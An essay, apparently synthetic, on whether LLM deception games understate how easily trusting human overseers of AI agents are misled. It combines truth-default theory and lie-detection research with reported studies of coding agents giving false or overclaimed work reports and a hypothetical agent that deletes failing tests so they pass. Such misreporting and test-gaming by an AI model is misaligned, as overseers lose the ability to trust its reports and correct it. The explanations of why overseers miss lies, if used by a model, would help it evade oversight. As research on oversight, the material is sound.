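# Do deception games understate how easily AI overseers are misled? Suspicious players and trusting reviewers

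## What separates a game opponent from a person who oversees an AI system?

Many language models now work as agents that edit files, run commands and report back on what they have done. Researchers often test how well these models can deceive by having them play games in which lying is part of the rules, such as Mafia, Werewolf and Diplomacy. People who use AI systems at work, by contrast, have a job to finish and a system that is supposed to help them, and usually nobody has told them to watch for lies.

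Two invented scenes show the difference. In a game of Mafia, seven people sit around a table, all knowing that two of them are lying about who they are. One of the honest players listens for a slip as her neighbour explains his last vote, because her side wins by catching slips. When the talking stops, she has to name somebody. If she names an honest player, her side loses a member, and everyone finds out within a minute that she was wrong.

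In the other scene, an engineer returns to her desk an hour after giving a coding agent a bug to fix. The agent reports that it found the cause, changed three files, and that all tests passed. She expects the report to be true because such reports usually are. She has to decide whether to merge the change, and nobody has asked her to judge whether the report is honest. Checking a true report would take her twenty minutes, but if she merges the change and the report is false, customers get the bug and she may never trace it back to the report.

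Psychologists call the engineer's state the truth-default, in which a person takes a message as honest because deception does not come to mind. Because her informant is a machine, automation bias (the tendency to leave an automated system's output unchecked) may add to her trust.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They note that developers rarely follow each action and often treat the agent's report as the main account of what changed. In 162 of the 435 reports they sampled (37.24%), the agent's own records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. When a user challenged a bad claim and the agent admitted it, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of the agent's response and execution time. These averages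 don't include the harm from false claims that no one challenged.

### How the games work

Mafia, also called Werewolf, is the standard hidden-role game, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side and must lie to win. The rules vary. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had ten copies of the language model GPT-4o play a version with two mafia members and eight bystanders. Each day, all the players talk for two and a half minutes and then vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and everyone learns that player's role. Each night, the mafia members confer in private and remove a bystander. The bystanders win once they vote out both mafia members, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players.

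*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) uses a version of Mafia with four players: one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always removes a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three remaining players then have two rounds of discussion and one vote, and the result depends largely on whether the surviving villager believes the detective or the mafioso. In a sample game, the detective, Diana, immediately announced that Bob was the mafioso. Bob called her claim suspiciously convenient. The villager, Alice, pressed Diana for her reasons and said she was leaning toward believing her, but then voted her out.

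Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, with a formula:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), *m* is how well the mafioso deceives, *d* is how well the detective gets the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the gap between them. If *m* equals *d*, or if *v* is zero, *p* is one half, the same as if the villager had tossed a coin. If *v* is 1 and *m* is one unit above *d*, *p* is about 0.73. The formula has no term for whether the villager considers that someone might be lying, and it needs none because she already knows from the rules that one of the other two players is the mafioso.

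Diplomacy has no secret roles. Seven players each openly control a European power, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate, then secretly write down their moves and reveal them simultaneously. Promises aren't binding, so a player can agree to support a neighbour and then attack her. But the powers start out roughly balanced, so it is hard to gain ground without trusting anyone. The Diplomacy player is therefore a little more like the engineer than the Mafia player is, because she has to rely on other people's word while knowing that they may break it.

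Deception games appeal to researchers mostly because lies are hard to prove in ordinary conversation. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the roles in a hidden-role game openly reward deception, and the closed rules make each deceptive act observable and scorable. In Diplomacy, researchers can check players' words against their moves. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between people and Cicero, a Diplomacy program built by Meta, and counted a broken commitment whenever a player promised a move that did not appear in that player's final orders. Their automatic check found about 71% of the broken commitments in a test sample, but only about half of the cases it flagged were correct. The human players also marked each message they sent as truthful or not, and each message they received as a suspected lie or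 not.

Scores on deception-game benchmarks can be hard to interpret. According to the survey of earlier work in *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), many of these benchmarks evaluate persuasion, accusation, coordination and survival, which are all parts of playing well. Winning is also a rough measure of how well a player deceives. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), a study of nine-player Werewolf, treats the final win rate as a high-variance signal.

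Kao and colleagues instead gave transcripts to a second model and asked it to name the two mafia members. They counted deception as better when the mafia members were harder to identify. The second model named at least one correctly in 52% of transcripts from the model games and 59% from games between people, while random guessing would have achieved roughly 38% and 40%, respectively. They conclude that the models deceive better. That may be right, but the gap could have other causes, since the models wrote about 110 words per message while people wrote about six, and the scoring treats everything a mafia member says as a lie.

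In all these games, the players know that there is a conflict. In the test by Ahn and colleagues, a version of Among Us in which two imposters hide among six crewmates, only the roles are secret. They contrast this with an earlier test in which one agent secretly obstructs partners who do not know that any conflict exists. Those partners are in a position much closer to the engineer's. Wongkamjan and colleagues also told their players before the game that a computer was taking part.

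### Who counts as an overseer

An overseer is anyone whose task includes checking what an AI system says or does. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides this work by when it happens. People steer an agent by setting limits and instructions before it starts, monitor it while it runs, and audit its output and records afterwards. Overseers look for different things, so they presumably differ in how suspicious they are.

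A *user approving actions* wants the task done. The agent asks permission to delete a folder or send an email, and the user clicks yes or no. OpenAI presented this arrangement as keeping the user in control when it announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025. Passi and Singh object that a pause button does little to help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done.

A *code reviewer's* job is to criticise the code, so she looks for bugs but may still take the note that came with it at face value. An *operator* runs agents for an organisation and watches their logs, which quickly become too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words in total, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

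A *safety evaluator*'s job is to find out whether a model misleads people. Of the four, she is most like the Mafia player, but she can't learn from a rulebook how many lies to expect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its published model assessments, and that the testing organisation METR has found models overclaiming.

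So not all overseers are trusting, and the same person also changes over time. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages from users who had challenged a false report, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The rate was still 30.71% when they excluded the first challenge. Dissatisfaction isn't suspicion, but a dissatisfied user probably reads the next report more closely.

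### Errors, lies and actions that nobody notices

Suppose the engineer merges the change and it breaks something. The agent may have misread the test output and given a false report without intending to deceive her. It may have falsely reported success to get the work accepted. Or it may have accurately reported that all tests passed, but only because it had deleted the ones that failed, and she never opened the list of changes. People would ordinarily say she was "misled" in all three cases, but the first is an error, the second a deception and the third an unnoticed action, and each calls for different evidence.

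An agent's mistaken report can look exactly like a lie to the person reading it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a database. It added calls meant to create the missing tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same failures. The agent's routine had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had done real work and made a false claim about it, but nothing in the account suggests that it meant to deceive anyone.

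Deception requires an aim to mislead, or at least something in the system that works like one, and this is hard to establish. Smyth and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of intent. They gave twelve models file-review tasks and compared each agent's final response with the record of which files it had opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. The response was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, either because it claimed a full review (52.8%) or because it did not mention the gap (27.5%). The prompts contained no pressure to lie. "Misleading" here describes what a reader would believe after reading the response, so the result is strong evidence that final responses are unreliable but weak evidence about why. False claims of a full review harm the reader whatever their cause, since agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8 times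 the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Lies are also hard to identify in Diplomacy, even with a clear record of moves. A player who promised to move to Sweden and went elsewhere may have lied, changed her mind, or made a mistake. Wongkamjan and colleagues observe that "I typed my order wrong, sorry" can itself be a lie, and that some top players deceive without saying anything untrue. They therefore asked the senders which messages were lies.

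When an overseer fails to notice something an AI system did, there may be no false statement to catch. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the numbers fell within tolerance, and even a reader who could spot every lie would have accepted them. The task counted as a success until someone went through the steps.

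Some games do include actions of this sort. Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of deception in their version of Among Us, 11 of which involve no words, such as pretending to carry out a task. But the crewmates know that anyone standing at a task may be faking it.

Evidence about one of these failures is therefore not automatically evidence about the others. A model that fools people in Mafia has shown skill at keeping up a false story under questioning. Whether it would slip a harmful change past a code reviewer depends on other things, including what the reviewer reads and how much code there is. A reviewer can also miss a planted bug without anyone deceiving her.

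### Counting hits and false alarms

Comparing players with overseers takes three numbers. Imagine that an overseer reads 200 reports, of which 20 are deceptive.

| | Judged deceptive | Accepted as honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reports | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest reports | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The *hit rate* is the share of deceptive reports that she judges deceptive, which is 12 of 20, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest reports that she judges deceptive, which is 18 of 180, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all reports that are deceptive, which is 20 of 200, or 10%.

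Accuracy can be a poor measure of how well an overseer catches deception. This overseer judges 174 of 200 cases correctly, or 87%. A colleague who never considers deception and accepts everything judges 180 correctly, or 90%, but misses all 20 deceptive cases.

The base rate also changes what an accusation is worth. In the table only 12 of her 30 accusations are correct. In a seven-player Mafia game two players in seven are liars, and everyone knows it. In the Diplomacy games of Wongkamjan and colleagues, people marked just 318 of the 7,395 messages they sent as lies, about 4%. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, roughly one accusation in five would be correct at that base rate. If 37% of reports were false, as in the sample of Yang and colleagues, nearly four in five would be. (The 37% counts whole reports with at least one unfaithful claim, honest errors included, so it does not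 show that agents lie more than Diplomacy players do.)

Hit rates in deception games come from players who already expect lies. An engineer overseeing an AI system has to consider that a report might be deceptive before she can try to tell whether it is false. As a hypothetical example, if she considered deception for one report in five, regardless of which reports were false, and caught 60% of the false ones among those, she would catch 12% of false reports overall. But she might also catch more lies than a player would, because she can rerun the tests, while a Mafia player has little to go on except talk and votes. Game results could therefore understate or overstate how easily an AI system can mislead an overseer who doesn't expect lies.

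## Why do people believe by default, and what makes them doubt?

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, built a theory of human deception around the truth-default, the state in which people believe what others tell them. His central claim is that people stay in this state unless something makes them think of a lie. Levine first sketched the theory in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) and gave the full version in his book *Duped* (2020).

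### From belief to suspicion

Suppose a manager asks an employee whether he has phoned a client, and he says yes. She believes him without considering whether he might be lying. Then the client emails to ask why nobody has called. Levine calls an event like this a trigger. If the trigger is strong enough, the manager becomes suspicious, meaning she thinks the employee may have lied but hasn't concluded that he did. She looks for evidence in her memory, such as whether he was in the office that morning, or in the phone log. If the log shows no call, she may decide that he lied, but if it shows a call to the client's old number, she goes back to believing him.

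A weak trigger may not start this process at all, and a strong one may come months after the lie. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, set out the theory's propositions in a table, which includes these triggers:

- The listener thinks the speaker has a good reason to lie.
- The speaker behaves as people expect liars to behave, for example by fidgeting or looking away.
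- The statement contradicts itself.
- The statement conflicts with something the listener knows or believes.
- A third person provides information that contradicts the statement.

The first trigger, a motive to lie, can raise doubt before anyone has said anything false. Levine holds that people seldom lie when the truth would serve them just as well, and that listeners know this, so they become wary when they see a motive. In Mafia, players know from the rules that some of them have a motive to lie, so this trigger is present before anyone speaks.

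Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that a question about honesty can also be a trigger. A researcher who asks people to rate a speaker's honesty has already made them think about deception.

A trigger can also mislead. Levine describes "mismatched" people, whose manner gives the wrong impression, so a listener can come to suspect an honest person who is awkward or nervous and fail to suspect a practised liar. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) uses himself as an example. He has no visual memory, so he can't describe in visual detail something he really saw, and a listener who expects such detail from honest witnesses might doubt him.

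### Not thinking of a lie, and deciding that there isn't one

In *When to believe lies*, a short essay for general readers, Levine remarks that most readers will not have wondered whether he really wrote *Duped* until they read that sentence. They then wonder, but he expects that few will seriously suspect the article of being fiction. His readers have moved from the truth-default to considering deception and judging him honest.

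Truth bias is the tendency to judge more messages honest than are honest. It can persist even after a person has stopped believing by default. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary of the theory on his website, Levine recalls that in his first experiment, as a graduate student, even the participants whom he and his supervisor had made highly suspicious were still truth-biased. A sceptical setting doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. In *Deception Detection in Politics*, Mattes, Popova and Evans (2021) asked people to spot dishonesty in videos of politicians' speeches, and the viewers still judged statements true more often than false.

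Levine uses the term "truth bias" a little more broadly in *Deception and Deception Detection*, where it includes passive belief. He measures it as the share of messages that people judge honest, which in his research is always above one half. This measure works well in a laboratory where half the messages are lies, but it can mislead elsewhere. If 93 of 100 messages are honest and a listener accepts 85 of the 100, she gets a high score of 0.85, even though she rejected 15 messages and only 7 were lies.

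The difference between the truth-default and truth bias matters for preventing mistakes. Two managers might both accept the employee's false "yes". One never wondered about it, and a warning might have made her check. The other did wonder, watched his face and decided that he seemed sincere. A warning would only have told her what she had already considered, and she needed the phone log. Someone who knows only that both managers accepted the answer can't tell which mistake each made.

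### Why believing usually pays

Levine at first attributed truth bias to flawed or lazy thinking. He now considers it useful, partly because communication could hardly work without it. If people had to check every piece of information before using it, he argues, they would be too uncertain to learn from each other or coordinate. He preferred the word "default" partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

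His other reason is that most messages are honest. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) analysed 632 people's reports of their own lies over 91 days. Lies made up 7% of their communication, and almost 90% of the lies were little white lies. About three-quarters of the participants consistently lied rarely, while a few prolific liars told most of the 116,366 lies. Levine (2025), in *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)*, says he and his co-authors have since described the same lopsided pattern in seven studies from five continents. Habitual liars may not report every lie, but even if the true share were twice as high, someone who believed everything without checking would be right about 86% of the time.

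Being right most of the time isn't enough to make trust worthwhile. Levine says that trust works well where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and that suspicion helps where deception is either common or harmful. Believing a white lie about a birthday present does no harm, but the harm from believing one false statement about whether a bridge is safe could outweigh the effort saved by a lifetime of not checking.

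The default also works less well for people who deal with a prolific liar. An accountant whose business partner lies constantly hears far more than 7% lies, but at first she has no more reason to doubt him than anyone else. Habits that suit conversation with people also may not suit other sources of information. An engineer who believed every coding-agent report in the sample that Yang and colleagues examined would have been misled much more often than people are in ordinary conversation, though the false reports may often have been honest errors.

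### How often people doubt without being asked

In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch or read a series of statements, usually half of them lies, and say which are true. Across hundreds of such studies, they average about 54% correct, compared with 50% by chance. Levine argues that this figure is a poor guide to ordinary life because the task itself makes people think about lies. *Effects of experimental procedures on lie recognition* (Ito and Morinaga, 2016) takes up his suggestion that the instruction to pick out liars acts as a "lie prime", and adds that thinking about lies may also make people estimate that lies are more frequent. Levine claims that without such a prompt, people's accuracy at detecting lies in real time is close to zero.

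Levine's favourite example comes from psychology experiments. Researchers often use confederates, assistants who pretend to be ordinary participants. Confederates lie about who they are for the whole session, and the real participants almost never suspect it. "Accuracy is near zero, not 54%," he writes.

The 54% covers both truths and lies, while the near-zero figure covers only lies, so the two aren't directly comparable. In a test with equal numbers of truths and lies, someone who never thinks of deception would score 50%, only four points below the average. A fairer comparison is with the share of lies that people catch in laboratory tests. That share is below 54%, since people in these tests do better on truths than on lies, but it is still far above zero.

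The confederate example is also an unusually hard case, because the participants see no motive for the deception, have never met the confederate, and have nothing to check the story against. It shows that people can miss a lie completely when nothing prompts them to think of one, but it is weaker evidence about a manager who could open the phone log.

Some researchers have tested more directly whether deception comes to mind. In *Documenting the Truth-Default*, Clare and Levine (2019) reported that people rarely assess honesty without being prompted. Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore looked for the limits of this in *The Truth-Default and Video Clips* (2020). They showed each participant one of six clips, including educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satire of one. Participants then listed their thoughts about the video, and a computer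 searched the lists for words related to deception. There was little sign of disbelief except for the satire, and even extreme implausibility did not make everyone doubt.

This method has the advantage of not mentioning honesty until the participant does. But a word search can miss doubts phrased in other words, and viewers may not write down their doubts at all. People also have a reason to keep doubts to themselves. Someone who claims to have witnessed a lie risks her reputation, especially if she turns out to be wrong, as ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue. This is probably a small problem when people list their thoughts about a stranger in a video, and a bigger one in any study that waits for them to accuse someone to their face.

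The clip study also measured how often people expressed doubt, which is different from how many lies they caught. It is good evidence that people seldom think of deception unless prompted. Levine's near-zero figure depends on the further assumption that people who don't think of deception won't detect it. That seems right at the moment they hear the lie, but it is wrong over a longer period, because people often discover by chance lies that they never suspected.

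### How people find out later

In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and describe how they found out. In Sánchez and colleagues' summary of the results, most students had learned the truth from other people, from physical evidence, from a conflict with something they already knew, or from the liar's own confession. The speaker's manner while lying had seldom given the lie away. Most liars were friends, partners or relatives, and most lies came out hours, weeks or months later.

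Several teams have repeated the study. When Masip and Sánchez combined the four studies available in 2019, 82% of the clues people reported came from outside the speaker's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself. One later study did not find this difference. All of these studies rely on memory and include only lies that were eventually discovered, so they can't show how many go undiscovered. They may also give too much weight to dramatic discoveries, which are easier to remember.

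To rely less on memory, Sánchez and colleagues asked students at the University of Salamanca to fill in an online survey each time they thought they had detected a lie. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. In 41 cases (61%), they had not been suspicious before they discovered the lie. They discovered only 43% of the lies within ten minutes of being told them.

The students listed 58 clues that led them to lies they discovered unexpectedly, and 48 of these had nothing to do with the speaker's behaviour. Nearly half of the 48 were pieces of evidence, such as a photograph that contradicts a story. The students had been suspicious before they discovered the remaining 26 lies, and about a third of the strategies they used to test their suspicions focused on the speaker's manner. But in 14 of the 19 cases where they named the strategy that had helped them most, it was one for getting outside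 information.

The study was small, and nobody checked whether the 67 statements were lies. The total is still strikingly low, given that the students knew the researchers wanted to hear about every lie they noticed. Five more students signed up but never filled in the survey, and the four who explained why all said they had discovered no lies.

Most everyday lies probably go unnoticed. People in the study by Serota and colleagues told about two lies a day on average. If the Salamanca students heard lies at the same rate, each would have heard about 140 in ten weeks, including roughly 15 that were more than white lies. They reported fewer than three each. The two groups differ in many ways, and the students were asked only about lies told to them in person, so the comparison is only rough.

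People seem to learn little from these experiences. In a 2015 study that Sánchez and colleagues describe, Masip and Herrero asked participants how lies can be detected, and the participants mostly mentioned behaviour. When they described a lie they had actually detected, they mostly mentioned other kinds of evidence.

This mistaken belief can lead people to let a speaker's appearance override much better evidence. In a 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues, observers who knew only each speaker's incentive to lie or tell the truth judged 97% of the statements correctly. Observers who could also see the speakers got 76% right, and those who could see the speakers but didn't know the incentives got 51%. Incentives are rarely so revealing outside a laboratory.

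### Is belief really a default?

Levine's theory draws on an older claim by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. Psychologists call this view "Spinozan", after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, notes that on this view neither effort nor warning can prevent the initial belief. Levine's truth-default is weaker, because a person who expects lies can abandon it before hearing the next statement.

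Street, a psychologist who rejects both versions, collects evidence against Gilbert's view. If people had to believe first and disbelieve later, disbelief should take extra effort, and distracted people should believe more. But in a 1997 experiment, suspicious participants judged about as many statements to be lies under a heavy mental load as under a light one. Street also cites work by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, who suggest that the support for Gilbert comes only from experiments with uninformative statements on topics the participants knew nothing about. People in that position may simply guess that a statement is true.

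Street's own theory, the adaptive lie detector account, centres on this kind of guessing. He distinguishes two kinds of information. The phone log is about one particular statement, the employee's claim that he made the call. The manager's experience that her staff are usually honest is about statements in general. According to Street, people rely on the first kind when it is good and fall back on the second when the first is weak or missing. Since speakers' behaviour reveals very little about whether they are lying, and most people are honest most of the time, the best guess is usually "true". Truth bias is then a sensible response to uncertainty, and people who expect most speakers to lie should be biased towards "lie" instead. Street points to police officers, who expect suspects to lie and do show this bias.

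Experiments give this account mixed support. Street and colleagues found in 2016 that people relied more on general information when clues about the particular statement were less useful, as Street had predicted. Their paper describes truth bias as "a smart guess in a low diagnostic world". An earlier test counted against the account. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Are you hiding something from me?*, reasoned that if people say "true" because they have to guess, they should do so less when they can answer "unsure". They showed 79 students videos of people describing countries they had or had not visited. One group had to choose between "lie" and "truth", and the other could also answer "unsure".

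When students had the "unsure" option, "truth" answers fell only from 54% to 50%, which was not a statistically significant change, but "lie" answers fell from 46% to 33%. So the students had been guessing, but many of their guesses had been "lie". Street and Richardson concluded that truth bias is more complicated than a best guess. Later experiments that Street cites found less truth bias when people could say they were unsure, so the question remains open.

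Street's main complaint about Levine's theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended. If someone becomes suspicious for a reason that isn't on the list, a defender of the theory can add it as a new trigger, so it's hard to imagine a result that would count against the theory. The complaint is fair about triggers, but the theory's claim that people rarely think of deception unprompted is easier to test. If viewers of ordinary lectures and speeches had listed many doubts about honesty, that would have been evidence against the claim.

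In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare their rival theories and agree that they propose very different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour. Levine's theory may be strongest at explaining why the manager doesn't ask herself whether the employee is lying, and Street's at explaining how she decides once she does ask. Evidence that people rarely consider deception therefore doesn't refute Street's account of how they judge it.

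The theories differ more about someone who knows that lies are common, such as a customs officer who has learned that 60% of the travellers in her queue will lie about what is in their bags. On Gilbert's view, she believes each traveller for a moment and then corrects herself, so more lies should get past her when she is tired or distracted. On Levine's view, her knowledge is itself a trigger, so she starts out suspicious, but she may well remain truth-biased and judge more than 40% of the travellers honest. Levine says he has never seen a bias towards "lie" in his own data. Street would expect the officer to lean towards "lie" with every traveller if she can't look inside the bags, but to rely on an X-ray image instead if she has one.

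Street admits that making people suspicious sometimes only reduces their truth bias, although his theory might seem to predict a reversal. He suggests that they combine the new information with a lifetime's experience of mostly honest people. His theory also doesn't predict a bias towards "lie" merely because lies are common. In a seven-player Mafia game with two mafia members, a player with no other evidence should still guess that any given neighbour is honest, because five of the seven are. Levine would also expect her to believe too much, despite her suspicion. Under both theories, a player can therefore know that she is being lied to and still trust the wrong person.

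## Does expecting lies make people better at catching them?

People in lie-detection experiments, like Mafia players, know beforehand that some of the speakers will lie. Their scores therefore show how well people judge once they have stopped believing by default. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of 206 papers and reports covering 24,483 judges. They left out studies in which the judges had training or a polygraph, or already knew the speakers. In a typical study, 41 people judged one message of about 52 seconds from each of 16 strangers.

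The familiar average of 54% correct comes from these studies. The judges recognised 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies, so people who were looking for lies still believed more than half of those they heard. The best of the 292 groups averaged 73%, and fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%.

Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing this ability altogether. The advantage over guessing is small but consistent, and relative to how much judges differ from one another, it is larger than about 60% of the effects social psychologists study. However, it is of little help to someone judging a single message.

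Levine explains the 54% by proposing that a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most reveal almost nothing through their manner. For example, if 16% of liars were transparent and judges guessed at random about everyone else, they would catch 58% of lies and recognise 50% of truths, which averages 54%. Real judges also tend to answer "truth", so their two rates differ from these. On this account, paying closer attention to the speaker wouldn't help much, because most liars show almost no signs of lying.

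Seeing the speaker doesn't help much either. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, people who watched silent video did worse than people who read a transcript, and transcripts worked about as well as recordings with sound. Having seen the same speaker before helped a little, raising accuracy from about 52% to 56%. But across all the studies, judges were more inclined to believe speakers they had seen before.

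*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies (which Levine calls the veracity effect), and researchers' habit of using equal numbers of each. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, 343 of the 384 groups judged exactly half lies and half truths. If the two accuracy rates differ, overall accuracy depends on the proportion of lies. The 54% figure therefore describes people in a test where half the messages are lies, and it may not hold for other proportions.

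### Separating skill from readiness to accuse

A judge can catch more lies by getting better at telling them from truths or by calling more statements lies. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each.

Suppose every message gives the judge some impression of dishonesty, weak or strong. Lies give a slightly stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap a lot because some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere. The judge picks a cutoff and says "lie" whenever the impression is stronger than that. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from lies and from truths, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, *c*, is how far the cutoff is from the midpoint between those averages.

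*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −0.5 × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16.

Bond and DePaulo's judges had a hit rate of 0.47. Since they recognised 61% of truths, they wrongly called the other 39% lies, so their false-alarm rate was 0.39. The calculation is then:

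*d′* = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

*c* = −0.5 × (−0.075 − 0.279) ≈ 0.18

A *d′* of zero would mean that the judges couldn't tell lies from truths, so 0.20 is poor. (Bond and DePaulo calculated *d′* separately for each group and got an average of 0.24.) The positive *c* means that the judges were reluctant to say "lie", which is truth bias. The invented overseer in the opening section, who caught 60% of deceptive reports and wrongly accused 10% of honest ones, would have a *d′* of about 1.5, which is more than anyone should expect from a person judging only a stranger's manner.

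When *d′* is low, lowering the cutoff to catch more lies also means accusing many more honest speakers. A judge with a *d′* of 0.20 would have to accuse about 86% of honest speakers to catch 90% of lies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, too, groups that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). They conclude that the groups differed mainly in how readily they said "lie", and much less in how well they told lies from truths.

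### What a warning changes

If people miss lies because they are too trusting, warning them should help. McCornack and Levine tested this on 107 unmarried couples in *When Lovers Become Leery* (1990). They expected moderate suspicion to work best, because too little would leave people gullible and too much would make them see lies everywhere. They reported that, under certain conditions, arousing suspicion substantially improved how well people detected their partners' deception, though even highly suspicious participants remained truth-biased.

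Levine came to see these results differently about ten years later, after Hee Sun Park, then a master's student, had the idea behind the veracity effect. She saw that researchers had to look at accuracy on truths and lies separately. If a warning mostly makes people say "lie" more often, they will do better on lies and worse on truths, and an overall score can hide both changes.

Kim and Levine tested the two explanations against each other in 2011. If there is a best level of suspicion, accuracy should rise and then fall as people become more suspicious. If suspicion has opposite effects on lies and truths, accuracy should rise steadily on lies and fall steadily on truths. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 participants, who then judged videotaped interviews in which people denied cheating. The results fitted the second explanation better. Levine says the gains and losses average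 out, leaving overall accuracy about the same.

The signal detection formulas show how this can happen. Suppose a warning leaves a judge's *d′* at 0.20 but makes her move her cutoff to the midpoint, so *c* falls from 0.18 to zero. Her hit rate would rise from 47% to 54%, and her accuracy on truths would fall from 61% to 54%. Her overall accuracy would stay at 54%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they fit the pattern Kim and Levine reported.

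Not every experiment has found this pattern. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, review several studies in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, and one in which it made experts, but not novices, less accurate. They suggest that many of the studies that found no effect had pooled lies and truths, so the two effects cancelled out. That seems likely, and it would mean that some of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers combined their results.

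High stakes for the speaker make the problem worse for a suspicious judge. Bond and DePaulo argue that people picture a liar as tormented by guilt and fear, and that an honest person desperate to be believed can look the same. Judges who watched silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% of those who did. When Bond and DePaulo compared across studies, they found no sign that strong motivation made liars easier to detect. In experiments that varied motivation directly, however, motivated liars were slightly easier to tell from truth-tellers.

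A suspicious personality doesn't seem to make people better at telling lies from truth either. Stel and colleagues describe a study in which trusting people were better than distrustful people at spotting lies in eight simulated job interviews, perhaps because trusting people get fooled more often and learn from it. But Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, cite a later replication that found no link between general trust and accuracy, only that more trusting people were more inclined to believe what they heard. In Bertram and colleagues' own three studies, with 679 participants, general trust didn't even predict how many uncertain statements people accepted, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". Those studies are only indirect evidence about lie detection, because doubting a general-knowledge claim is different from doubting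 a person.

### Can distrust make people worse than chance?

Stel and colleagues argue that distrust can backfire, leading people to judge honest speakers more deceptive than liars. In their explanation, distrust makes people think deliberately, and they then rely on false beliefs, such as the idea that liars avoid eye contact.

Stel and colleagues had some participants squint while watching videos, to make them distrustful without telling them so. Others opened their eyes wide, which was meant to make them trusting. In the first study, 93 students watched eight suspects being questioned, some of whom had stolen $100 from an envelope. All the suspects denied it. The students who squinted rated the honest suspects as more deceptive than the liars, 4.15 versus 3.27 on a seven-point scale. The wide-eyed students did nearly the reverse, rating the honest suspects 3.27 and the liars 4.22.

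In the second study, 54 students each watched one of four silent clips. Squinters rated honest speakers as more deceptive than liars, with average scores of 5.31 and 3.19, a difference of about two standard deviations. Students who opened their eyes wide, or who had no instructions about their eyes, showed no significant difference. When asked to explain their judgments, squinters who had watched an honest speaker mentioned more false clues than those who had watched a liar, and this accounted for part of the effect.

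Levine agrees that distrust hurts people's judgements of honest speakers, but he doesn't believe the rest. The results clash with hundreds of others, in which people do slightly better than chance. He also thinks the explanation can't work, because relying on a worthless clue, like tossing a coin, pulls accuracy down towards 50% but not below it. To do much worse than that, people would need a clue that reliably points the wrong way. He cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained people to look for the wrong behaviours, and even those people did no worse than chance.

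He suspects that the particular speakers were the problem. With only a handful of them, a few "mismatched" people can produce almost any result.

Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, reply that Levine has confused distrust with suspicion. A suspicious person is unsure about someone's motives, while a distrustful person expects them to be bad. All their participants knew that they would be judging truthfulness, so all were somewhat suspicious, and the squinting added distrust. The experiments in Bond and DePaulo's collection did not add distrust, so they can't show its effect. Stel and van Dijk also say that one of the false clues does point the wrong way, since people think that liars move their hands more when they actually move them less. In the second study, 27.8% of the participants mentioned hand movements. Stel and van Dijk concede that false clues explain only part of the effect.

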